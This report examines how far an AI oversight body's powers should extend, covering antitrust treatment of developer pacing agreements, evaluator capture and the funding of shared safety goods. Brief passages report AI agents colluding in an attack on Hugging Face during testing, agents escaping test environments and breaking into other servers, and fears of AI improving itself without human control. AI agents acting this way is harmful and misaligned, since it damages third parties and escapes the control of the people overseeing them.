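# How far the powers of an AI oversight body should extend: preventing collusion and funding shared goods, or licensing and enforcement as well

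## The powers an oversight body can hold

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them, the developer's revenue, or both. A small number of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An oversight body is any agency, or any private organisation with a government's authority, whose standing task is to oversee those companies. People who agree that such a body should exist disagree about what powers it should have. Some favour a very small body that would prevent developers from making harmful agreements with each other and pay for safety work that no company will fund alone. Others favour one that can also inspect a model, withhold permission for its release, shut it down and punish its developer.

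The table lists seven powers that an oversight body might hold, roughly from least to most intrusive. It shows what each would mean for a developer that has finished training a model and plans to release it next month.

| Power | What the body may do | What it means for the release |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | Pay for tests, data and research | An outside group tests the model at public expense, if the developer agrees to share it |
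| Police agreements | Investigate and break up harmful agreements between developers | The body can act if the developer and a rival have fixed a price, or agreed to skip a costly test |
| Require information | Demand documents and incident reports | The developer must hand over its own test results |
| Inspect | Examine models, systems and staff, directly or through an auditor | Outsiders run their own tests, whether or not the developer likes it |
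| License | Forbid an activity until the body permits it | The release waits for a decision |
| Stop | Order a halt to training, release or use | The release goes ahead unless the body steps in |
| Punish | Impose fines or seek criminal penalties | The developer pays afterwards if it broke a rule |

This order is rough, and legislators do not adopt the powers one at a time. The powers also work poorly in isolation. A body that can order a halt but cannot inspect has to rely on the developer's own account of the danger, and a company has little reason to comply with a demand for documents if it faces no penalty for ignoring it. Licensing and a power to stop can both keep a model off the market, but they have different effects when the overseer is slow or short of staff, because delay holds up a release that needs a licence but lets through one that the overseer would have to stop.

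### Two tasks or more

Much of the argument about how far an oversight body's powers should extend relies on four ideas from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker, who therefore tends to ignore it. For example, when a developer's AI agents escape from a test and break into another company's servers, the other company bears much of the damage. A public good is something that its provider cannot keep anyone from using and that one person's use does not diminish, such as a published method for checking whether a model can help design a pathogen. A club good is not diminished by use either, but its provider can withhold it from people who do not pay, as with an incident database open only to subscribing developers. Shared goods, meaning safety resources that benefit many parties but that few will pay for alone, can be public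 goods or club goods. Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen its terms without losing so many customers that the change becomes unprofitable. A developer with the only model able to do a certain job would have market power.

A two-task body would only prevent collusion and fund shared goods. The argument for this limit is that competition already gives developers some reason to make products customers can trust, and that ordinary law on negligence, fraud and computer crime already covers much of the harm AI does. On this view, two problems remain that no company will correct by itself. Rivals can agree on prices or terms to gain market power that none of them has alone, and each developer does better by letting the others pay for shared safety research. A public body can deal with both problems without ruling on which models are dangerous. Officials know less about the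 models than developers do, and what they learn goes out of date quickly, so every further power would require judgements they are badly placed to make. It would also give large companies something to lobby for, such as a licence that keeps out newcomers or an inspector who goes easy on them.

That position combines several arguments, and most of the people who make them stop short of its conclusion. The best-documented argument is that officials lack technical knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write of the American government's "dearth of technical expertise" and show how quickly a technical rule can become outdated. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. At about the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model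 that owed much of its ability to a different training method and to extra computing time spent on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude from this that the law should cover large developers as companies and pay less attention to the properties of particular models. They suggest that the main task of regulation, for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. An oversight body would probably need some power to require information to do that.

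The argument for relying on existing law has a similar limit. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) describes himself as cautious about new regulation and prefers to govern AI through the laws of each industry. Yet he would require developers to watch for unauthorised activity by their agents and to report serious incidents, and he likes the idea of giving independent evaluators real access to internal models. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, argues that the cost of rules that differ from state to state falls most heavily on small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he and his fellow panellists at a Washington event in December nevertheless agreed that AI needs more oversight. Since each strand of argument bears on a particular power beyond the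 two basic tasks, the two-task body is more useful as a test than as a description of anyone's programme. Such a body would also still face some of the problem of ignorance, because someone there would have to decide which AI tests to fund.

The case for wider powers starts from externalities. Even a developer that has made no agreement with anyone and can use the best publicly funded tests may release a model that endangers outsiders, because it earns the revenue while much of the harm falls on others. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government centre founded in 2023, tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that such cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when public and company assessments of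 safety differ. A developer may not even know what it ought to disclose. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that her officials had learnt of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Some mistakes are also permanent, because once people have widely copied a model, its developer may have no reliable way to recall it. If these points are right, somebody outside the company needs the authority to inspect models and sometimes to block their release.

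The British committee lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards, among them access to models, independent verification, incident reporting, a power to stop and liability for harm. None of the ten concerns collusion or the funding of shared goods. The regulator the committee wants could pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. But a list of missing powers does not show that a regulator would use them well, and the objection that officials know too little applies to this regulator too. To address this, the committee would have ministers decide which risks society should accept, AISI supply the technical evidence, and the regulator enforce the result. This helps only while AISI can hire and keep people who understand the newest models, and the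 committee thinks the government has to protect AISI's access to them.

### Four meanings of collusion

Collusion occurs when parties who should act independently agree to benefit themselves at others' expense. In AI oversight, four kinds of parties can collude, and a remedy for one kind may not work against another.

Collusion between developers is a familiar problem in competition law. Two companies might fix the price of access to their models, or agree that neither will pay for an expensive safety test. A pacing agreement, in which developers limit how fast they make their models more capable, is harder to classify because it could both protect the public and reduce competition between the companies. Lorica notes that coordinated slowdowns raise questions about competition, but considers short delays to finish safety tests a reasonable compromise.

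A developer and its overseer collude when officials go easy on the company in return for a favour, such as a future job. Regulatory capture is broader and covers any steering of an overseer's decisions towards the interests of those it oversees, with or without such a bargain. Outsiders often cannot tell whether either has occurred, or which. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a New York Times account of a case in the neighbouring field of chip exports. Agents of the US Commerce Department had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case passed to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure. The sequence of events understandably aroused suspicion, but it does not prove that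 there was a bargain.

An evaluator can also collude with the firm it evaluates. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). This incentive is well short of a corrupt deal, but it is enough to cause trouble. Lorica draws a comparison with the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which were paid by the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many shaky ones. An expert panel that advises California's governor has proposed that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that developers no longer choose their own.

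Finally, AI systems can act together against the wishes of the people in charge of them. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents, about 700 of them joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is open to question whether software agents can "agree" to anything, but such cases pose a practical difficulty for an overseer because no company may have intended the result.

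The two-task position concerns collusion between developers, and "collusion" means that from here on unless other parties are named. Breaking up price-fixing does not stop auditors from being lenient or groups of AI agents from colluding. This report discusses those other forms of collusion later.

### Where three governments stand in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and relies mostly on voluntary safeguards, though several states have passed transparency or audit laws, as Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, explains. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. But developers don't need a licence from the office before a release. The United Kingdom funds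 a respected testing institute but has no legislative framework for frontier AI and no regulator with power over developers. All three also have general competition law, which applies to agreements between AI companies.

European officials have begun with the milder of their new powers. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about how many incidents their agents had caused and which of those incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations can follow.

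Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself without human control. The measures he announced are among the weaker powers described here. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services, and asks companies to be transparent and work with AISI. The only bill in the announcement deals with the cyber security of essential services and their suppliers.

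The American position is the most likely to change, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November. Lau and colleagues report that they won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173. The new members take their seats in January. The president has favoured voluntary safeguards and, according to Prothom Alo's *Democrats take US Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump*, has threatened to veto any "insane" bills.

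According to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats are four senators short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to hold up legislation. They are eleven senators and about thirty representatives short of the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a veto. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes but that overriding a veto would be hard. He sees uncertain signs of veto-proof majorities for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and emergency shutdown.

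The election is weaker evidence of what voters want than it may appear. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That question combines model safety with electricity bills and local building disputes, and a voter angry about a data centre may have no opinion on licensing.

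Bills already before Congress would grant some of the stronger powers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July by a Republican and a Democrat, would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California's vetoed bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting its clause on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, so that stricter state rules would survive. The White House has instead asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

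States may well act before Congress resolves that dispute, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas without the president's signature, and incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. The first new federal pressure on developers in 2027 could easily be a demand for documents.

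## Preventing collusion between AI developers

An oversight body charged with preventing collusion could draw on well-developed law. The United States has prohibited harmful agreements between competitors since the Sherman Act of 1890. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the prohibition, and state attorneys general and private parties can sue under it. These enforcers would know what to do if two AI developers secretly fixed the price of access to their models, but they would find it much harder to judge an agreement to pace development.

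### How American law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains the people who sign it, so the courts have long read the section as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. Because the section applies only to agreements, Anthropic would not break it by deciding on its own to hold back a model for six months, but might break it by agreeing with OpenAI that both companies would hold back their models.

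Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", whatever the reasons for them. These include fixing prices, rigging bids, dividing up a market and limiting output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, considers the choice between the two methods decisive for a pacing agreement, because a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court has classed as a bare limit on output. The firm cites a 1990 Supreme Court decision against a group of lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers argued that better pay would give those defendants a better defence, but the court condemned the boycott without deciding whether they were right.

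Limits on output are on the list because they have much the same effect as fixing a price. When every producer makes less, buyers pay more. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's explanation for the outright ban, from a 1984 case about televised college football, that the probability of harm to competition "is so high". But the court did not apply the ban in that case. Sports teams have to agree on some things with their rivals or there is no league, so the justices weighed the television restrictions under the rule of reason, and still struck them down. Lawyers for AI developers could try a similar argument, but they would have more trouble with it, since frontier models can exist without an agreement to slow down.

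A restriction may also escape the outright ban if it is "ancillary", meaning that it is secondary to a legitimate joint project, reasonably necessary to it, and no broader than it needs. Suppose two developers build a shared test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and agree that neither will release a new biology model until the test is ready. The delay limits output, but it supports the test and ends when the test is ready. If they instead agreed to release nothing for a year and added a promise to do some testing in the meantime, the delay would be the main purpose. The French technology site Clubic explains that the ancillary argument becomes much weaker once a pause is the core of the agreement.

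A developer that violates antitrust law can owe private plaintiffs three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest cartels as crimes. Even an investigation that finds no violation can last for years, require millions of pages of documents and tie up hundreds of employees' devices.

### Agreements to slow down

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks that a coordinated pause may be the AI industry's most valuable safety measure and also the one most likely to break competition law. He argues that a developer achieves little by pausing alone, because its rivals take the lead. He cites a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead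 thinks this was because no company could be confident the others would follow. That is plausible, but the companies may also have thought that a pause was a bad idea then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

The most detailed pause plan Felstead examines is by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and the other developers would receive a warning and stop work on similar models. Researchers would investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it, and everyone would resume work once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

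The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each one decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little for a court to object to. If they sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat it as a bare limit on output and condemn it outright. In an intermediate version, each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. His most troubling observation is that the features that would make a pause work, such as written commitments, a duty to notify rivals, a system of verification and penalties for leaving, would also give a plaintiff good evidence of an illegal agreement.

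Developers might do no better under the rule of reason, because only benefits to competition count there. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An AI developer that says competition makes models dangerous is making a similar argument. Felstead thinks the two cases could be distinguished, since the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought anything from the developers, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out whether a court would accept the distinction.

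David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. This argument puts safety in terms that a competition court accepts, because a disaster could shut down much of the market. But the court would have to believe the disaster was likely enough to justify the output lost in the meantime. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers made their position worse by talking about slowing down at all, when they could have proposed to write safety protocols together and treated later releases as a by-product. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes a promise to slow down collectively from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company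 sets its own timetable. Better wording helps only if it describes a different agreement, however. A court is unlikely to be persuaded if it finds that the companies wanted the delay and added the protocols for appearance's sake.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, gives joint research some protection from antitrust liability. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures in research, production or standard-setting. If participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss instead of three times that amount. A joint laboratory that develops safety tests could probably qualify. But the act excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research, and a pacing agreement, in which developers promise to slow down, is meant to restrict that research. Holland & Knight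 describes the act's protection as partial, and a pacing agreement may get almost none.

Developers can also ask the government about a plan before carrying it out. In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC gives similar advisory opinions. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, such guidance governs only the agencies' own enforcement. A judge may find it persuasive in a case brought by a state or a customer, but does not have to follow it. The agencies also once had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described some kinds of cooperation they would not challenge. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies opened an inquiry into replacements in February 2026 and took comments until May.

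### The request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face in July had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider arrangement with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that some useful coordination between companies was "legally challenging". He wrote that the government could mediate, or it could stay out of the discussions and "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal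 agreement* (2026).

It is unclear how narrow such a waiver would be. Amodei asked for protection for conversations, but the limits he has in mind could apply to the computing power used in training, how training runs are set up, or the use of AI to improve AI. Miller (2026) reads the request as permission for rivals to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown. If the waiver covered only talks, the companies would be exposed to liability under section 1 as soon as they agreed on something. Extending it to the resulting agreement would set aside section 1 for restrictions on output, which it treats most strictly.

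Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, gave the most hostile reply. Speaking at Georgetown University on 15 September, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because he suspects they are trying to keep out competitors. The Indian Express reports that he was giving his personal opinion and added that the president would set the government's AI policy.

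Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was friendlier. He thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety, and said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that none had yet asked for one. Woodward also said the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing information about cyber-attacks.

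Two officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, wrote that existing laws could deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating and that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Chris Lehane, head of global policy at OpenAI, agreed in part, even though his company stood to benefit from an exemption. He said that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on AI risks for several weeks, which he compared to cooperation between airlines, and that the companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety.

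These replies offer limited reassurance, because none of the four people is reported to have said that rivals may agree to slow down. Woodward, Kanter and Lehane were talking about cooperation on safety in general, and Khan about products that are already dangerous. Kanter's point that a company can make a safe product by itself is true of much safety work, but Amodei worries that such a company would lose its market to a less careful rival.

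Officials also cannot promise that nobody else will sue. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. The evidence in press accounts is mostly public statements. Amodei published his proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

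A court may well decide that a few approving posts do not amount to an agreement. Altman publicly backed Amodei's call and, according to the Los Angeles Times, welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements, but endorsing a rival's opinion is different from promising the rival to act on it. Still, the suit shows that a friendly meeting at the Justice Department gives companies little protection from lawsuits. If they signed a real pacing agreement, they would face the same plaintiffs with better evidence.

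Antitrust specialists seem to prefer guidance to new legislation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them about a safety exemption in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One asked for prompt replies to requests for business review letters, and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

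### What developers may tell each other

The guidance that Woodward might update is a joint statement the Justice Department and the FTC issued in April 2014. Companies were reluctant to warn each other about cyber-attacks because they feared that enforcers would see the warnings as collusion. The agencies replied that properly designed sharing of this information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. They meant technical data, such as the signature of malicious software or a way to block it. A bank that receives such a signature can protect its customers, but it learns almost nothing about what its rival plans to charge for a mortgage.

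Developers can likewise share much safety information about AI while disclosing little of commercial value. For example, a developer could warn its rivals about a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, or describe how its agents got out of a test environment. But sharing release dates or capability limits can reduce competition, because a developer that knows its rival will release nothing before June has less reason to hurry. The Mondaq analysis notes that the 2014 statement covered threat data, not output, prices or strategic plans, so it does not settle whether rivals may discuss how capable their models should be or when to release them.

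Some safety information is also commercially sensitive. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can break into a kind of server that earlier models could not. Other developers need the warning so that they can check their own models for the same ability. But they would also learn how far ahead the developer is and perhaps when to expect its next product. An enforcer that wants to allow the warning but forbid the commercial signal has to decide how much detail other developers need, which is partly a technical question.

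Shared security work can also protect a company's commercial position. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have cooperated against Chinese companies that copy their models, partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was asked about this in April. He declined to discuss the case but said that his office monitored such matters. Copying can remove the original developer's safeguards. It also produces cheap competitors, which the original developer would want to stop even if the copies kept those safeguards.

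Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic set up to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, raises a different antitrust question. Its members share sensitive technical information and have exclusive access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic described as far more capable than any publicly available model. AI Central reports that an April article in the journal ProMarket argued that this arrangement could violate section 1, and that AI companies have a record of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting access to their models. The danger to competition here is exclusion, because security companies outside the consortium have to compete with members who have a better tool. But the model could help attackers as well as defenders, so opening the consortium to everyone would defeat its purpose. Whether the restriction was reasonable depends on how dangerous the model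 would have been in general use, which Anthropic was in the best position to know.

### An agreement to be no cleaner than the law requires

Besides agreeing to be too careful, developers might agree to be less careful than competition would make them. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and a former deputy head of the antitrust division, said in Clubic that developers could be accused of manipulating quality if they agreed not to adopt safety measures. The best precedent comes from European carmakers.

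Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Carmakers can remove much of this pollution by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. A car that uses more of the solution can clean its exhaust more thoroughly but needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about the system. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and exchanged information about how much of the solution their cars would use. Each could then be fairly confident that the others would not clean their exhaust much better than the law required.

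The European Commission decided in July 2021 that this was a cartel. It objected that the companies had the technology to do better than the legal minimum and had agreed not to compete on it. They had not fixed a price, and the Commission did not need to show that their cars broke the emissions limits. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, a total of €875 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines partly because it had never before condemned a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

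It also did not object to some of the carmakers' cooperation, including work on a standard filler neck for the tank and on quality standards for the solution. That distinction would be useful for AI. If developers agree to run at least a certain safety test, each company is still free to do more, but an agreement that nobody will do more removes the reason to do it. An oversight body would therefore have to check whether a common safety standard also works as a ceiling.

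Enforcement was easier in this case than it would often be for AI. The law already set a limit on emissions, engineers could measure what came out of an exhaust pipe, and nobody doubted that less pollution was better. If two AI developers agreed to drop an expensive test for deceptive behaviour, an enforcer would have to know whether the test works before it could judge how much harm the agreement had done. Dropping a test that would have caught dangerous models would be much like the carmakers' agreement, whereas dropping one that catches nothing would stop the developers wasting money.

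### A game with two developers

In a simple game that illustrates the problem, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful with their next model or to rush it out. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's, in arbitrary units of profit.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A rushes** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A earns 6 by being careful and 8 by rushing. If B rushes, A earns 1 by being careful and 3 by rushing. A does better by rushing in either case, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both rush and earn 3 each, although they could have earned 6 each by being careful.

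An informal promise is not enough, because each developer still gains 2 by breaking its word while the other keeps it. The developers need a way to detect cheating, perhaps with evaluators inside each company, and a penalty of more than 2. With both in place, each developer's payoff can rise from 3 to 6.

The result of this game affects the public in two ways, although the public is not a player. If both developers are careful, customers wait longer for better models. We assume this delay makes them worse off by 4. Careful development also reduces the expected harm to outsiders, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. We compare a case in which the models are very dangerous with one in which they are not.

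| Effect of an agreement to be careful | Very dangerous models | Less dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to outsiders | Falls from 10 to 2 | Falls from 3 to 2 |
| Benefit to outsiders | 8 | 1 |
| Cost of delay to customers | 4 | 4 |
| Net effect on the public | Gain of 4 | Loss of 3 |
| Joint gain to the developers | 6 | 6 |

An enforcer who looked only at the market could not tell the two cases apart, because in both the companies sign the same contract, delay their models by the same amount and gain the same profit. They would also be equally eager to sign, so their enthusiasm is not evidence that the agreement protects anyone. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in *The American Conservative*, suspects that it is evidence of the opposite, since a slowdown would let unprofitable companies spend less on training without fear that a rival would overtake them. In the game, this suspicion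 is right about the companies' motive in both cases, but in one of them the agreement still serves the public. To decide correctly, the enforcer needs an estimate of how much harm the extra care prevents. The break-even point is 4, the cost of the delay.

Someone who distrusts such estimates might prefer a fixed rule. A ban on all pacing agreements gives up the gain of 4 whenever the models are very dangerous, and a general exemption causes the loss of 3 whenever they are not. If *p* is the probability that the models are very dangerous, the public's average gain from the exemption is 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 3, which is positive only when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. So whoever chooses the rule still has to judge how likely the models are to be very dangerous, though only once.

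The enforcer's judgement can be useful without being very good. Suppose both cases are equally likely. A ban is then worth nothing, and a general exemption is worth 0.5 on average. An enforcer who examined each agreement and classified four in seven correctly, or about 57%, would do as well as the exemption, and a more accurate one would do better. At 90% accuracy, the average gain would be 1.65. These figures depend on invented payoffs and leave out the cost of the investigation. They do suggest that official ignorance is a weaker objection than one might expect if the enforcer's judgement is mediocre, and a much stronger one if it is hardly better than a coin toss.

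Two features of the game are open to dispute. The first is that it does not count the developers' profits as a gain to the public. If it did, the agreement would produce a net gain of 3 even when the models are less dangerous. But counting profits would also justify an agreement that did nothing for safety, since the developers' gain of 6 exceeds the customers' loss of 4. Competition law would prohibit little if a cartel could use its own profits as a justification.

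The payoffs may also be wrong. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, responded to Amodei's call by arguing that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. If he is right, a lone rusher might earn 5 instead of 8. A developer would then do better to be careful if its rival is careful, but would still do better to rush if its rival rushes. Each developer would mainly need assurance about what the other was doing. Conversations might be enough to provide it, and the narrow waiver that Amodei asked for would suit this game much better than the original one. Zuckerberg's argument is weakest where the victims are not customers, because a buyer whose AI agent works well has little reason to stop using it when it damages a stranger's server.

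Current American law mostly avoids the comparison in the table by not counting benefits to outsiders. One of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors defends this on the grounds that weighing safety against competition is "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies" and that the engineers' case may forbid it. If so, the agencies will block some agreements that would have made the public safer. Leaving safety out also depends on someone else being responsible for it, and no one would be in a country whose only oversight body was limited to preventing collusion and funding shared goods.

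Felstead would prefer Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Amodei has since moved in the same direction and was asking for mandatory limits by the end of November. Such a law would move the technical judgement from the competition enforcer to whoever sets the thresholds. Setting them is well outside the two tasks of preventing collusion and funding shared goods.

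The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting developers keep the exemption for cooperating on security threats if they promise to release capable models for anyone to download, on a predictable schedule and after independent risk evaluations. More competition among companies hosting those models might lower prices and make up for some of what customers lose under the exemption. The arrangement would still require expertise, because an evaluator would have to decide which models are safe to release to everyone.

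A body limited to preventing collusion and funding shared goods could get a technical opinion from a testing institute, much as a court hears expert witnesses. But the institute would need evidence about unreleased models, and that evidence would come from the developers who want their agreement approved. Those developers would have a strong incentive to show the body the results that make their models look dangerous, just as developers accused of agreeing to skip a test would want to show that the test was useless. To check either claim, the body would need some power to demand the rest of the results.

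## Funding shared safety goods

The second task of a two-task body is to fund shared safety goods, such as the testing institute that advises a competition enforcer. How much public help these goods need depends partly on whether a provider can exclude people who do not pay.

| Good | Can the provider exclude non-payers? |
|---|---|
| Held-out tests, whose questions stay secret so that developers cannot train models on them | Yes, though anyone can use the results once they are public |
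| Testing facilities, such as secure computers | Yes, and space is limited, so one developer's use may delay another's |
| Incident databases | Yes, but the database becomes less complete with every developer that stays out |
| Threat intelligence, such as a warning about a new way to defeat safeguards | Only at first, because recipients can pass the warning on |
| Computing power for outside researchers | Yes, though everyone may benefit from what the researchers find |
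| Basic alignment research, on how to make AI systems do what people intend | No, once the researchers publish it |
| Trained evaluators | Yes, but an employer cannot stop them from taking their training to another job |

Only the basic research comes close to a pure public good. Developers could organise several of the others as clubs, and to some extent they already do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a programme for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities.

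But excluding non-payers from a safety test, unlike excluding them from a golf club, can put outsiders at risk, because a developer without access to the test may release its model anyway. A provider that could charge for a safety good may therefore do better to give it away.

In a March 2024 blog post, Beren called evaluations of dangerous capabilities a clear public good, which a nonprofit or a government body could supply if nobody else did. He thought the same of alignment research. He also opposed restrictive licensing, which brings him close to the view that an oversight body should only prevent collusion and fund shared goods, but he would have accepted mandatory evaluations that were not too burdensome for new companies.

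### A test suite that no developer will buy alone

Suppose a suite of safety tests costs $100 million to build and is worth $30 million to each of five developers, because it would catch faults that might otherwise lose them customers. Once the suite exists, all five can use it. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $70 million, so none will. Yet the suite would be worth $150 million to the five together, $50 million more than it costs.

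The developers could split the bill. The table shows what happens if those who pay share the cost equally, in millions of dollars.

| Developers who pay | Share of each payer | Net gain of each payer | Gain of each non-payer |
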